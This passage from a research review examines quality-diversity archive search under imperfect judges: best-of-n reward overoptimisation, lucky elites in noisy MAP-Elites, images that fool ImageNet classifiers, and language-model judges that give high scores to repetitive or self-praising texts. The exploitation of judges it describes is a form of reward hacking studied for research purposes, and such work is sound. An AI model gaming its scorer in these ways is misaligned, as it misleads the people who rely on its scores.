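where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further selection cannot raise the bound and risks overoptimisation.

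They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they tried best-of-$n$ up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. This score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by a factor of only 1.4 over that 500-fold range. They compare the process to choosing among independent normal values with noisy information, much like the first worked example.

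For an archive, this suggests that the amount of data used to train the judge limits how many candidates per cell are worth comparing. This is an inference, because no experiment in this line of work used cells. The gold standard in both best-of-$n$ studies was also a learned model, so any error it shared with the proxy would have counted as quality.

*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) used a different kind of imperfect score to compare five ways of generating candidate transformations for training image classifiers. The selection score came from one pass through the training data, and the real outcome came from 20. On one image dataset, the score and the outcome correlated at 0.76, and the five methods ranked almost the same on both. On another, the correlation was close to zero, and a brute-force search through thousands of candidates had the highest average selection score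 but the worst average outcome.

The paper attributes this to picking the highest of thousands of noisy scores, which the language model methods avoided by proposing only 10 to 270 candidates. The normal model supports only part of that explanation, because with a correlation of zero, a larger pool should bring no improvement but shouldn't do worse than a small one. The last-place result may therefore reflect chance or weaker candidates.

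### Lucky solutions in noisy archives

Research on archives has mostly studied random error, under the name uncertain quality-diversity. The evaluators are simulators with hand-written scores, and a solution's score can vary between evaluations because of sensor noise or a slightly different starting position. Flageat and Cully (2020) point out in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* that a mediocre solution can keep its cell for the rest of the run after one lucky evaluation, because only a higher score can displace it.

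Luck also accumulates. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes how a lucky elite can be displaced only by an even luckier solution, which pushes the recorded scores to unrealistic levels. Suppose a cell receives 100 nearly identical controllers, each evaluated once. Selection then mostly picks the luckiest evaluation, so the elite's score exceeds its true quality by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise.

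Researchers measure how illusory such an archive is by building a corrected archive:

1. Evaluate every elite many more times.
2. Take the average or median of its new scores and of its new descriptors.
3. Place it in an empty grid according to the new descriptor.
4. If several elites land in the same cell, keep the one with the best new score.

Some cells end up empty because their elites belonged elsewhere. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* settled on the median of 512 re-evaluations, after finding that the estimates stopped improving much beyond that number. The search never sees these results. The loss is then the fraction of the original QD score that disappears:

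$$\text{QD-score loss} = \frac{\text{QD score} - \text{corrected QD score}}{\text{QD score}}$$

The measured damage is often large. Flageat and Cully added noise to the scores and descriptors of three tasks: a mathematical function, a robot arm and a six-legged robot. Fewer than 20% of MAP-Elites' elites were in the right cell after 50 re-evaluations. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* found that MAP-Elites had the highest QD-score loss of the methods compared. Even an archive of random solutions had a significantly smaller loss on three of four tasks. On the simulated two-legged walker task, the random archive also had the higher corrected QD score. The paper's explanation is that MAP-Elites keeps evaluating similar solutions until one of them gets a lucky evaluation.

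A high QD score can therefore be misleading when comparing algorithms. In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), MAP-Elites had a significantly higher QD score than another algorithm on a simulated hopping robot, but its solutions performed worse when rerun than the archive had recorded.

The rule for keeping winners is only part of the cause. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* tested a variant that manages its archive exactly as MAP-Elites does but makes half of its new candidates with reinforcement learning. The variant's best recorded score fell by less than 20% on re-evaluation in all four tasks, and by less than 5% in two of them. Plain MAP-Elites had a significantly larger drop. Reinforcement learning seems to have steered the search towards controllers that perform consistently, so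 their recorded scores depended less on luck.

*Don't Bet on Luck Alone* shows how much a search can recover. Its repair method takes finished solutions and adjusts each one, over many repeated evaluations, so that it stays in its cell and scores well there. It then works outwards into empty cells. These are the median corrected QD scores, on a scale where 1,024 cells can each contribute at most 1:

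| Simulated task | MAP-Elites alone | Repair, starting from a MAP-Elites archive | Repair, starting from one optimised solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 506 | 722 | 587 |
| Four-legged robot | 118 | 766 | 581 |
| Two-legged walker | 67 | 81 | 248 |

MAP-Elites alone had at least as many evaluations as the repaired versions, so the gains did not come from a larger budget. A diverse starting archive helped on two tasks. On the walker, starting from a single solution optimised for its average score worked much better.

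Searches can also re-test elites during the run. Extract-MAP-Elites, introduced by Flageat and colleagues in 2025, uses a quarter of its evaluations to re-test elites already in the archive. It removes an elite, evaluates it again and returns it with its updated estimate, possibly to a different cell. Each cell also keeps up to seven reserves in case its elite moves or loses its place. The method matched or beat the best existing method on every task. Adding the same re-testing to the reinforcement learning variant improved its corrected QD score on all three tasks, with no extra evaluations.

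### Errors that repeat

Re-evaluation corrects for luck but not for a judge's consistent errors. To see why, split the error into a consistent part $c$, which is the same every time the judge scores a given solution, and a random part $r$, which changes. The average of $M$ evaluations is

$$\bar{s} = q + c + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j$$

The random part shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$, but the consistent part does not change. If the judge always gives the same input the same score, as an image classifier or reward model normally does, there is no random part to remove.

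In the first worked example, the 1,000 elites had a QD score of about 3,550 and a true total of 1,770. If all of the error were random, re-evaluation would lower the QD score to 1,770, a loss of 50%. If all of it were consistent, the score would stay at 3,550, with no loss, although the solutions would be no better. A low QD-score loss therefore shows that a judge's scores are repeatable, but they could still be wrong.

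The two kinds of error also behave differently when solutions reproduce. Flageat and Cully's deep grid stores up to 50 solutions per cell and lets each newcomer replace one of them at random, regardless of score. A lucky solution's offspring usually don't share its luck, so over time the cell fills with solutions that really score well. The method left only 20% of cells misjudged in their noisy tasks. An exploit's offspring can inherit the feature that the judge overrates, so they would score well again and the exploit could survive.

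Repeated judging has a cost even when the error is random, because it leaves fewer evaluations for new candidates. Suppose each cell in the first example has a budget of 100 evaluations:

| Evaluations per candidate | Candidates per cell | Elite's quality / error if the error is random | Elite's quality / error if the error is consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 / 1.8 | 1.8 / 1.8 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
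| 10 | 10 | 1.5 / 0.1 | 1.1 / 1.1 |

When the judge's error is random, judging each candidate four times removes three quarters of the elite's error and barely lowers its quality. When the error is consistent, the extra evaluations add no information. The elite's error still falls, but only because the elite is selected from fewer candidates, and its quality falls by the same amount.

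## Image classifiers as judges: fooling images and recognisable ones

An image classifier normally makes the same error each time it scores the same image, so re-evaluation cannot remove the error. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed how large these errors can get when MAP-Elites optimises a classifier's score. Their judge was AlexNet, a neural network trained on 1.3 million photographs to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They hoped to evolve recognisable images, but many of the results were patterns that people could not identify, although AlexNet assigned them to a class with more than 99% confidence.

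### One cell for each class

The archive had 1,000 cells, one per class, and the score in each cell was AlexNet's confidence that the image belonged to that class. AlexNet scored each new image for all 1,000 classes at once, and the image replaced the current elite in every cell where it scored higher.

Every image competed in all 1,000 cells, whereas in standard MAP-Elites each image competes in only one. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments and lists the original settings as 400 images per generation. Over 5,000 generations, each elite was therefore the best of 2 million images. Because the archive did not split the candidates among cells, it could not reduce the selected error that way.

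Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of encoding an image. The direct encoding stored three colour values for each of 256 × 256 pixels. Each image started as random noise, and at first each value had a 10% chance of changing whenever the program copied the image.

The indirect encoding was a small pattern-producing network that takes the position $(x, y)$ of a pixel and returns its colour. Its nodes use functions such as sines and bell curves. Passing $x$ through a bell curve makes the picture symmetrical from left to right, and passing $y$ through a sine makes it repeat from top to bottom. A single change to the network can alter the whole picture, so the images tend to have regular patterns.

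There was good reason to expect this second encoding to produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website where people choose which images reproduce, had already used it to evolve images of recognisable objects, and AlexNet's top label for these images was often related to the name people had given them.

| Images | AlexNet's median confidence |
|---|---|
| Evolved with the direct encoding, 20,000 generations | 21.59% |
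| Evolved with pattern-producing networks, 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
| Real photographs that AlexNet classified correctly | 86.7% |
| Real photographs that AlexNet classified wrongly | 33.7% |

The direct encoding did much worse but still produced images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. The images from pattern-producing networks scored about as high as correctly classified photographs, so a confidence threshold could not have separated them. On a smaller network that classified handwritten digits, images from both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations.

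Nguyen and colleagues judged for themselves whether the images were recognisable. They also noted that many of the patterned images contained features of their class, and a person who knew the label could often see why AlexNet had assigned it. The starfish image combined orange with the blue of water, the baseball had red stitching on white, and the remote control was a grid of buttons.

### What the archive contributed

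Nguyen and colleagues report that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same result, and that they chose MAP-Elites because it needed less computation. By their account, the archive neither caused the fooling nor prevented it. They did not publish the data for this comparison, but other experiments support their claim.

One is the paper's own test of gradient ascent, which needs no archive. Gradient ascent starts from the average training image plus a little noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the classifier's confidence in one class. It reached 99.99% confidence with images that were mostly unrecognisable.

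Gupta and colleagues also built a search without an archive, which they call SPOOF. It starts from a black image for each class, gives one colour channel of one random pixel a random value, and keeps the change if the confidence rises. They ran it against AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. These are the median confidences when every method had 50,000 evaluations per class:

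| Judge | MAP-Elites, pattern-producing networks | MAP-Elites, direct encoding | SPOOF, no archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.15% | 99.91% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.82% | 79.51% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.41% | 99.49% | 99.61% |

SPOOF did this while changing fewer than 4% of the pixels. Its results show that a simple single-objective search can find exploits about as extreme as those of MAP-Elites. The comparison does not isolate the effect of an archive, because SPOOF also starts from a different image and makes smaller changes.

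The archive did increase the number of exploits from a single run. AlexNet's confidences for one image add up to 100%, so no image can score above 50% in two classes, and an archive full of high scores has to contain many different images. The images also varied widely in appearance, though they could have looked alike, since earlier research had shown that imperceptible changes to an image can change the label a network gives it.

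Within a run, images for closely related classes often shared a design. One kind of pattern scored highly for three types of lizard, and another for three types of small, fluffy dog. Other runs found different patterns for the same classes, so Nguyen and colleagues concluded that there are many ways to fool the same network for each class. A single archive could not have shown this, because it keeps only one elite per class.

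### Why the confidence was so high

AlexNet first computes a number $z_i$ for each class $i$, and then turns these numbers into confidences:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

The network's confidence in a class depends only on the differences between the class scores. If one class scores 10 higher than each of the 999 others, its confidence is 96%, even if all the scores are lower than for a real photograph. The network has no class for "none of these", so a few features that favour one class over the rest can be enough to produce high confidence.

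Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis is similar. A classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$, which requires only boundaries between the classes. The region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that contains photographs. The classifier labels an image deep inside the region with high confidence, even if the image resembles nothing in the training data. A model that also learned $p(x)$, how likely the image is to occur, could lower its confidence in such images. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this, because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to ImageNet.

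Many of the patterned images repeated one element many times, and deleting the extra copies often lowered AlexNet's confidence slightly. This suggests that the network had learned the parts of objects better than their overall structure.

The search did worst on dogs and cats, which make up an unusually large share of the classes. One possible reason is that AlexNet was trained on more pictures of them and so learned them better. The other is that a pattern that suggests one breed of spaniel also suggests the others, so the formula gives no breed a much higher score than the rest. If the second reason is right, adding similar classes makes a classifier harder to exploit.

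### Other networks as a check

A second network can serve as an outside check. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the same ImageNet network from different random starting points and evolved images against the first. The second network gave 64% of these images the same label as the first did, but both networks gave at least 99% confidence to only 6% of them.

A network with a different design was a better check. AlexNet matched GoogLeNet's label on only 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. The second judge in Shihab and Afrin's maths experiments was a far weaker check, although a slight rise in score is easier to achieve than a matching label.

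The check became weaker once it was part of the score. Nguyen and colleagues ran a search that scored images by the average confidence of three networks: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, fooling images for 231 of the 1,000 classes had an average confidence of at least 90%. Since no confidence exceeds 100%, an average of 90% requires at least 70% from every network, so these images fooled all three. The median over all classes was 65.2%, lower than the 88.11% for AlexNet alone, though this search was also 1,000 generations shorter. Adding judges with different designs probably reduced the exploitation but did not come close to eliminating it.

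### Retraining on fooling images

Another possible defence is to train the network to recognise fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for them, retrained the network and ran the search again.

On handwritten digits, training 15 networks in succession did not stop the search from finding fooling images. Although these images made up about a quarter of the training data by the last round, the search still reached a median confidence of 99.15%. The median had fallen to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it recovered in the next round each time.

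On ImageNet, a single round of retraining lowered the median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. This required 9,000 images in the new class for fooling images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class. "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" suggests that the defence may have worked better here than on MNIST because patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

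The retrained network had learned the style of images that pattern-producing networks make, including good ones, and may not have learned what makes an image unrecognisable. When Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the new class. As the judge for an archive, it would penalise many of the solutions the researchers had hoped to find.

The improvement on ImageNet did not hold up when Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment. They too retrained networks with an extra class of fooling images, and then ran MAP-Elites with the same budget as before:

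| Judge | Encoding | Median confidence before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Pattern-producing networks | 90.81% | 83.97% |
| AlexNet | Direct | 99.91% | 99.72% |
| ResNet-50 | Pattern-producing networks | 51.62% | 60.05% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct | 79.51% | 2.60% |
| ViT-B/16 | Pattern-producing networks | 79.48% | 75.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct | 99.49% | 99.95% |

Retraining clearly worked in only one of the six cases, ResNet-50 with the direct encoding. But it did not protect ResNet-50 from every search, since SPOOF reached 99.72% on a retrained version when it had 150,000 evaluations per class.

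### Newer vision models

Networks developed after AlexNet (2012) classify photographs much more accurately but are not consistently harder to fool. With the original budget of 8,000 evaluations per class, Gupta and colleagues' directly encoded images reached a median of 25.89% on AlexNet, 28.67% on ResNet-50 and 95.08% on ViT-B/16. The vision transformer, the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool with noise. ResNet-50 was generally the hardest for MAP-Elites to fool.

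All three are classifiers trained on ImageNet. The results may not apply to larger models trained on images and text, which can label an image as showing nothing recognisable.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images altered to be unrecognisable while a network still classifies them confidently. The attacked network's confidence stayed at 100%, while recognition by other networks, which stood in for human viewers, fell to zero. A detector based on low confidence caught none of these images. Another detector measured how far the network's internal features for an image were from those for normal images. It caught nearly all of the altered images on a small ResNet, but at most half on a vision transformer.

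Either kind of check could help screen a finished archive, but a search that included such checks in its score might find ways around them, as happened with the three averaged networks.

### Recognisable images from the same method

Some of the images evolved against AlexNet did look like their class, including a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a strawberry and a monarch butterfly. Nguyen and colleagues entered a selection of their images in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming and won an award. The exhibition accepted 35.5% of submissions and gave awards to 21.3%.

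In 2015 the same three researchers proposed the Innovation Engine, a more ambitious use of the method. It would combine a diversity-driven search with a network that recognises interesting differences, and so produce a continuing stream of new creations. Lehman, Risi and Clune (2016), in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, describe the first version, which again used MAP-Elites, pattern-producing networks and one cell per ImageNet class, with a classifier's confidence as the score. They report that many of its images resembled creative depictions of real objects.

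The recognisable images therefore came from almost the same set-up as the fooling images, so they are not evidence that an archive filters out exploits.

The work on Innovation Engines claimed that the archive worked better than evolving each class separately, and attributed this to goal switching, in which the offspring of one class's elite becomes the elite of another class. *AI-GAs* (2019), a later paper from the same line of research, calls goal switching essential to avoid local optima. *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2016 version of the Innovation Engines study, 17.9% of new elites came from a parent in another class.

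This can be consistent with the earlier remark that single-class evolution gave the same result, because a search may reach higher confidence with an archive even though both kinds of search produce fooling images. Higher confidence does not establish that the images became more recognisable.

Jónsson and colleagues applied the approach to sound and found the opposite ranking. Their judge was YAMNet, a network trained to recognise 521 classes of sound. They picked ten classes, such as banjo and whistling, and also evolved sounds for each separately. The single-class runs scored higher on average, although their results varied more and their evolved networks were much more complex.

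Jónsson and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that their narrow choice of classes may explain it. The budgets also differed, with 50,000 iterations for each single-class run and 300,000 for MAP-Elites across all 521 classes. The single-class runs had about 87 times as many iterations per class, though MAP-Elites could enter each sound in every cell.

Jónsson and colleagues found that many of their system's high-scoring sounds were not realistic examples of their class, especially outside music. They attribute this to how easily neural networks are fooled. They did not compare how realistic the two methods' sounds were, so the single-class runs' higher scores could reflect better sounds or larger errors by the classifier.

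### Objects scored from six views

Lehman and colleagues made the judge's task harder to exploit by evolving three-dimensional objects. A pattern-producing network took a position in space and returned the density and colour of the material there. A graphics program then drew the object from six directions, turning it by 45 degrees each time, and a version of GoogLeNet classified each picture. The score combined a simulated step, the drawing, with a learned judge. For each class, it was the product of the six confidences:

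$$f_i(x) = \prod_{v=1}^{6} p_i(\text{view } v \text{ of } x)$$

Multiplying the confidences from all views penalises an object that looks right from only some directions. Suppose one object has a confidence of 0.99 in five views and 0.1 in the sixth, while another has 0.7 in all six. The first has the higher average, 0.84 against 0.7, but the second has the higher product, 0.118 against 0.095.

The search found simple ways to score well from all six views. Many of its objects, such as goblets and joysticks, looked roughly the same from every side. Others, such as the banana and the matchstick, consisted of several copies of the object, and this repetition again raised the classifier's confidence.

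Lehman and colleagues also let the background colour evolve, because a network might recognise a fish only against blue. This raised the scores significantly without improving the objects. In two long runs of 2.5 million evaluations each, 18.2% and 15.1% of the classes reached an average confidence above 0.85 across the views. Progress often stalled on specific dog breeds and on complicated scenes such as a grocery store.

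The sound experiments suggest why the views had to be combined in one score. Jónsson and colleagues noticed that an elite scored as a half-second sound was often unconvincing at other lengths. They then gave each combination of class and length its own cell, using five lengths from half a second to ten seconds. Only about 120 of the evolved networks held cells at two lengths, and only a handful at three. Separate cells let solutions specialise in one condition, whereas multiplying the scores forces a solution to do well in all of them. An exploit that works from only one angle could therefore win a cell if each angle had its own, but would score badly if the scores for all angles were multiplied.

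Lehman and colleagues also chose five objects, had them 3D printed and showed photographs of the prints to the same network. Its top label was correct for the starfish. It labelled the mushroom a bolete, which is a type of mushroom, but labelled the jellyfish a conch and the hammerhead shark a hammer. For the goldfinch, the closest labels were other colourful birds, ranked fifth and ninth. Some features had survived printing, but five hand-picked objects are weak evidence about the archive as a whole.

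They also asked 23 people to answer 20 questions. Each question named a class and showed three pictures to rank by resemblance to it:

- an object that the network assigned to the class with more than 95% confidence
- an object with about 20% confidence for the class
- an object that the network confidently assigned to a different class

People ranked the first two significantly higher than the third, and the third was not the overall favourite in any question. The high-scoring objects therefore tended to resemble their class. But Lehman and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the first two, so the study gives little evidence that raising the confidence from 20% to 95% made an object more recognisable. The questions also covered only classes in which the search had reached high confidence.

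### What made some images recognisable

The encoding limited which exploits the search could easily reach. Pattern-producing networks tend to generate symmetry, repetition and smooth shapes, which many real objects have, while changing pixels independently mostly produces noise. But the encoding alone did not prevent fooling images, since the best-known ones were made with it.

The gradient ascent experiments support the same conclusion. When Nguyen and colleagues added penalties and blurring that favoured smoother images, the results became more recognisable, but confidence usually fell. The mildest version lowered average confidence from 99.99% to 98.6%. With stronger blurring, images for many classes never reached 99% confidence, though some were clearer.

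Whether a high-scoring image was recognisable also depended on the class. People recognise a keyboard mostly by its grid of keys, which also sets it apart from other classes, so an image with only that grid can still look like a keyboard. Orange on blue is enough to set a starfish apart from most other classes, so for classes like this an image can score highly without showing the object's shape.

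Finally, people recognised more when they knew what to look for. Nguyen and colleagues called their images unrecognisable to someone who had not been told the class, while participants in the 3D study saw the class name in every question. The findings therefore conflict less than the two studies' conclusions suggest. Some of the 2014 images might have done well in the later ranking test, and people might have struggled to name some of the 3D objects unaided.

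## Language models as judges of text: what human readers thought of the winners

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reports human ratings of the winning short texts from an archive search and a single-objective search that used the same judge. Readers preferred the archive search's texts on two story-writing tasks and the single-objective search's texts on a third task, where the judge's instructions left out most of what makes a text good. None of the image, sound and object studies included such a comparison.

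### How the judge scored and sorted texts

A language model with 13 billion parameters wrote the texts, and a 70-billion-parameter model, which the researchers had trained to follow instructions, judged them. For the spy and politician stories, the judge's prompt described a good story as one that flows, has an interesting plot, and doesn't repeat itself or include stray titles and web addresses. For opinion pieces about eating vegetables, the "quality" question was only whether the text was on that topic.

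The score, which came from the judge's probabilities for "yes" and "no", was in effect

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

A score of 0.99 means that the judge gave "yes" 99 times the probability of "no", and 0.999 means 999 times. The difference reflects the judge's confidence that a text qualified, which may have little to do with how good the text was.

The judge placed texts in cells the same way, by choosing between "horror" and "romance", a happy ending and a tragedy, or, for opinions, "positive" and "negative". The outermost of the 20 cells each covered 0.005 of the range, and the middle two each covered 0.3. These unequal cells gave a higher QD score than equal cells for opinions but a lower one for genre.

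The researchers compared five methods, each of which wrote 2,000 texts per run. Every prompt contained three example texts, and the methods differed in where the examples came from:

- fixed examples: the same three hand-written texts every time
- shuffled examples: the same three texts in varying order
- random search: a pool of everything written so far
- quality-only search: the 100 highest-scoring texts so far
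- archive search: the elites in the archive

Afterwards, the researchers sorted every method's output into the same 20 cells and took the highest-scoring text from each of five cells. If a cell was empty, they used the nearest filled one. Because every method's output was reduced to one winner per cell, the human comparison tests the choice of parents, not the effect of that rule. Even the method that used fixed examples, which involved no search, relied on the judge to pick the best of about 100 texts per cell.

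### What the readers preferred

Two people rated each text from 1 to 5, considering its flow, plot, repetition and relevance to the topic. They did not know which method had produced it. They also labelled it as one of the two kinds (such as romance or horror) or as neither.

The human QD score combines the ratings and labels. It takes the average rating for each of the three labels found in a set of five texts, adds these averages and divides by the maximum of 15. These are the averages over the three tasks:

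| Method | Human quality rating | Human QD score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 4.133 | 0.767 |
| Archive search | 3.900 | 0.772 |
| Quality-only search | 3.533 | 0.650 |
| Shuffled examples | 3.500 | 0.696 |
| Random search | 3.300 | 0.606 |

The fixed examples have the highest quality rating, but the archive search has the highest QD score, because the QD score is lower when a set is missing a label. Five perfect stories that all read as romances would have a quality rating of 5 but a QD score of 1/3. The archive search's lead of 0.005 is too small to matter, since two raters' QD scores for the same set differed by as much as 0.4.

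The fixed examples' high rating also partly reflects human writing, because the language model kept close to the hand-written texts in its prompt and sometimes copied whole passages from them.

The averages conceal a reversal between tasks. The next table gives the human rating for each task, followed in brackets by the judge's average score for the same five texts:

| Task | Fixed examples | Quality-only search | Archive search |
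|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 5.0 (0.957) | 3.8 (0.976) | 3.2 (0.997) |
| Stories, cells by genre | 3.4 (0.940) | 2.9 (0.831) | 3.7 (0.956) |
| Stories, cells by ending | 4.0 (0.962) | 3.9 (0.963) | 4.8 (0.992) |

On the opinions, the judge ranked these three methods in the opposite order to the readers. The archive search raised the judge's score the most, but the readers ranked its texts last. On both story tasks, the judge and the readers both ranked it first.

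The judge's instructions may explain the difference. Readers marked texts down for repetition, which the opinion question never mentioned, and the archive search's opinions became repetitive. One opinion stated three times that its author would rather eat scrambled eggs for breakfast. The judge scored it 0.998, but readers gave it an average rating of 2.5. The story instructions covered more of what readers wanted, so raising the score was more likely to improve the text. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the study did not test this explanation.

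The evidence is thin. Each method's overall average comes from 15 texts, five from a single run on each task. The archive search's lead of 0.37 points over quality-only search is about one standard error, even if the 15 texts count as independent, so it could easily be chance. The two raters differed by 0.9 points on average, and all six people who took part were authors of the paper or their colleagues. The models date from 2023.

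### High scores for poor texts

Across the whole study, human ratings generally rose with the judge's score, but this relationship did not hold for scores between 0.995 and 1. Seven of the archive search's 15 rated texts scored in that range, compared with one of the 60 from the other four methods. Those seven had an average human rating of 3.4, while the archive search's other eight averaged 4.3. Five of the seven were opinion pieces, so the weaker instructions may account for much of that gap.

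The researchers also tried a novelty search that accepted only texts scoring at least 0.8, a threshold they chose using the human ratings. A fixed threshold should reduce the pressure to raise scores by the last fraction of a percent. This variant generally had a lower QD score than the archive search, but no one rated its texts, so readers might still have preferred them.

The worst results came from archive searches that started without hand-written examples. Their average human rating was 2.233, compared with 3.900 for searches seeded with such examples, and their human QD score was 0.383 instead of 0.772. The judge's QD scores were similar for both, so the search's main measure showed little sign of the difference in human ratings.

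In one of these unseeded archives, four of the five rated texts praised a story instead of telling one. One read, "The story is well written and has a lot of suspense." The judge scored these four texts between 0.977 and 0.998, but both raters gave each the lowest mark. In an unseeded opinion archive, all five texts repeated a version of the prompt's opening line, "Here is a random opinion piece". The judge scored each at least 0.993, but none had an average human rating above 2.

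These archives contained four and five exploits, but all the exploits in each archive used the same trick. Dividing texts by genre or sentiment didn't protect against this because a text in any cell could use either trick. The study has no human ratings for an unseeded quality-only search, so it can't show whether the archive made the problem worse.

Adding a requirement to the instructions did not ensure that the judge applied it. The story instructions included a warning against titles, yet three of the five winners in another unseeded run consisted of real book titles followed by a spy plot in brackets. The judge scored these three between 0.982 and 0.996, while both raters gave them 1. A separate run, which sorted stories into cells by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, had a QD score of 19.6 out of 20, although some stories left out one of the two required characters.

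The ratings also depended on how the search wrote new texts. A slower version of the search replaced one of the three examples in a parent's prompt instead of choosing three new ones. Without seeds, this raised the rating for opinions from 1.7 to 4.3 under the same judge, but it lowered the rating for the ending task from 3.6 to 2.6 and made almost no difference for genre.

### When the cells kept better texts

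The embedding judge, which scored opinions by their similarity to a query, did worse than the yes/no judge in all four matched comparisons. In the standard seeded set-up, its archive had an average human rating of 1.7, against 3.2. In one of its other runs, the readers' ranking was the exact reverse of the judge's:

| Sentiment cell, from 0 (negative) to 19 (positive) | Judge's score | Human rating |
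|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 3.5 |
| 19 | 0.695 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 0.807 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.820 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.937 | 1.0 |

The top scorer was "You are an opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods." It nearly repeats the query and expresses no opinion, so it landed in a middle cell. Texts needed a clear opinion to reach the cells at either end, but this made them less similar to the query and lowered their scores. An ordinary list of the highest scorers would have dropped these better texts first.

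Diversity helped here because the descriptor separated the exploit from the better texts, whereas genre did not separate stories from praise for stories in the same way.

### How well people agreed with the cells

The researchers grouped the judge's 20 cells into two kinds and a narrow neutral group to compare them with the human labels. The judge agreed with an individual rater on 73% of texts, as often as the two raters agreed with each other. No judge could have exceeded 86.5%, because a judge can match at most one rater when the two disagree.

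The judge's agreement with the raters rose from 73% on all texts to 82% on texts where both raters chose the same label, and to 95% where they also agreed that the text was not neutral. The higher figures leave out texts that people found ambiguous. An archive has to place every text, so 73% is the more relevant figure, though it measures agreement on only three broad groups rather than 20 cells.

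Changes that improved the stories did not always improve the genre labels. When the judge's genre prompt included four or eight worked examples, human ratings of story quality rose from 3.43 to about 4, but agreement on genre fell from 80% to between 57% and 67%.

Poor texts are also hard to classify. Raters gave many of the self-praising texts the neutral label, so fewer kinds counted toward the human QD score. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) similarly reports that human readers ranked one method's poor-quality stories lower for diversity than an automatic measure did. The paper suggests that people hesitate to call a set of stories diverse when the stories are bad. An exploit can therefore lower a human QD score through both its rating and its label.

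### Larger models, poems and programs

The judge's score could also miss real improvements. Readers rated genre stories from larger models higher, with averages of 3.43 for the model with 13 billion parameters, 3.60 for 30 billion and 4.03 for 70 billion. The archive's QD score did not rise with model size and was lowest for the largest model.

The researchers then had GPT-4 write and judge poems, which were sorted into 25 cells by genre and tone. The archive search reached a QD score of 130, compared with 76 for poems written independently and 99 for repeated rewrites of one starting poem. No human readers rated the poems, so it is unknown whether the archive search produced better ones. In most genres, higher-scoring poems tended to be longer. One "limerick" that GPT-4 rated 9 out of 10 had five verses, although a limerick normally has one.

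Programs allowed a more exact check. GPT-4 wrote 100 solutions to a sorting problem using archive search and another 100 independently, then scored them for quality and classified them by efficiency and difficulty. The archive search had a quality-diversity (QD) score of 47 out of 90, and independent writing had 43. Hand-written tests showed that 77 of the archive search's programs were correct, compared with 78 of the independently written ones. Of the archive search's programs, 53% used something other than bubble sort, compared with 5% of the others. The search increased variety without an obvious loss of correctness, though on only one problem.

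### Later archive searches

*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolved short lists of numbers that steer a language model's writing. GPT-4 scored each text, with 40% of the weight on coherence and 30% each on fluency and relevance. The resulting archive reached a quality-diversity (QD) score of 63.3, compared with 44.8 for the method from *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*.

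Most of that gain came from filling more cells. Coverage rose from 37% to 52%, while the QD score per filled cell was almost unchanged. The cells were defined by an embedding and hand-written measures of sentiment, formality and readability, none of which GPT-4 could influence.

Guo and colleagues compared their judge with 300 human annotations and found a rank correlation of 0.84, but they do not report human ratings of the final elites. A good correlation over a broad sample is weak evidence that the judge is accurate at the top scores, where the earlier judge had failed. They also re-evaluated 10% of the elites at a time and used median scores, which corrects only for random error.

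For programs, they scored candidates with hand-written tests and checked the archive by training a model on its solutions. That model solved 68.2% of held-out problems, compared with 63.0% for one trained on the older method's archive. This is useful evidence about variety, but it doesn't test a learned judge of quality.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, used human judgements to define the cells instead of the score. A person sees three solutions and says which of the second and third is more like the first. If the answer is the second, training reduces

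$$\max\big(0,\ m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\big)$$

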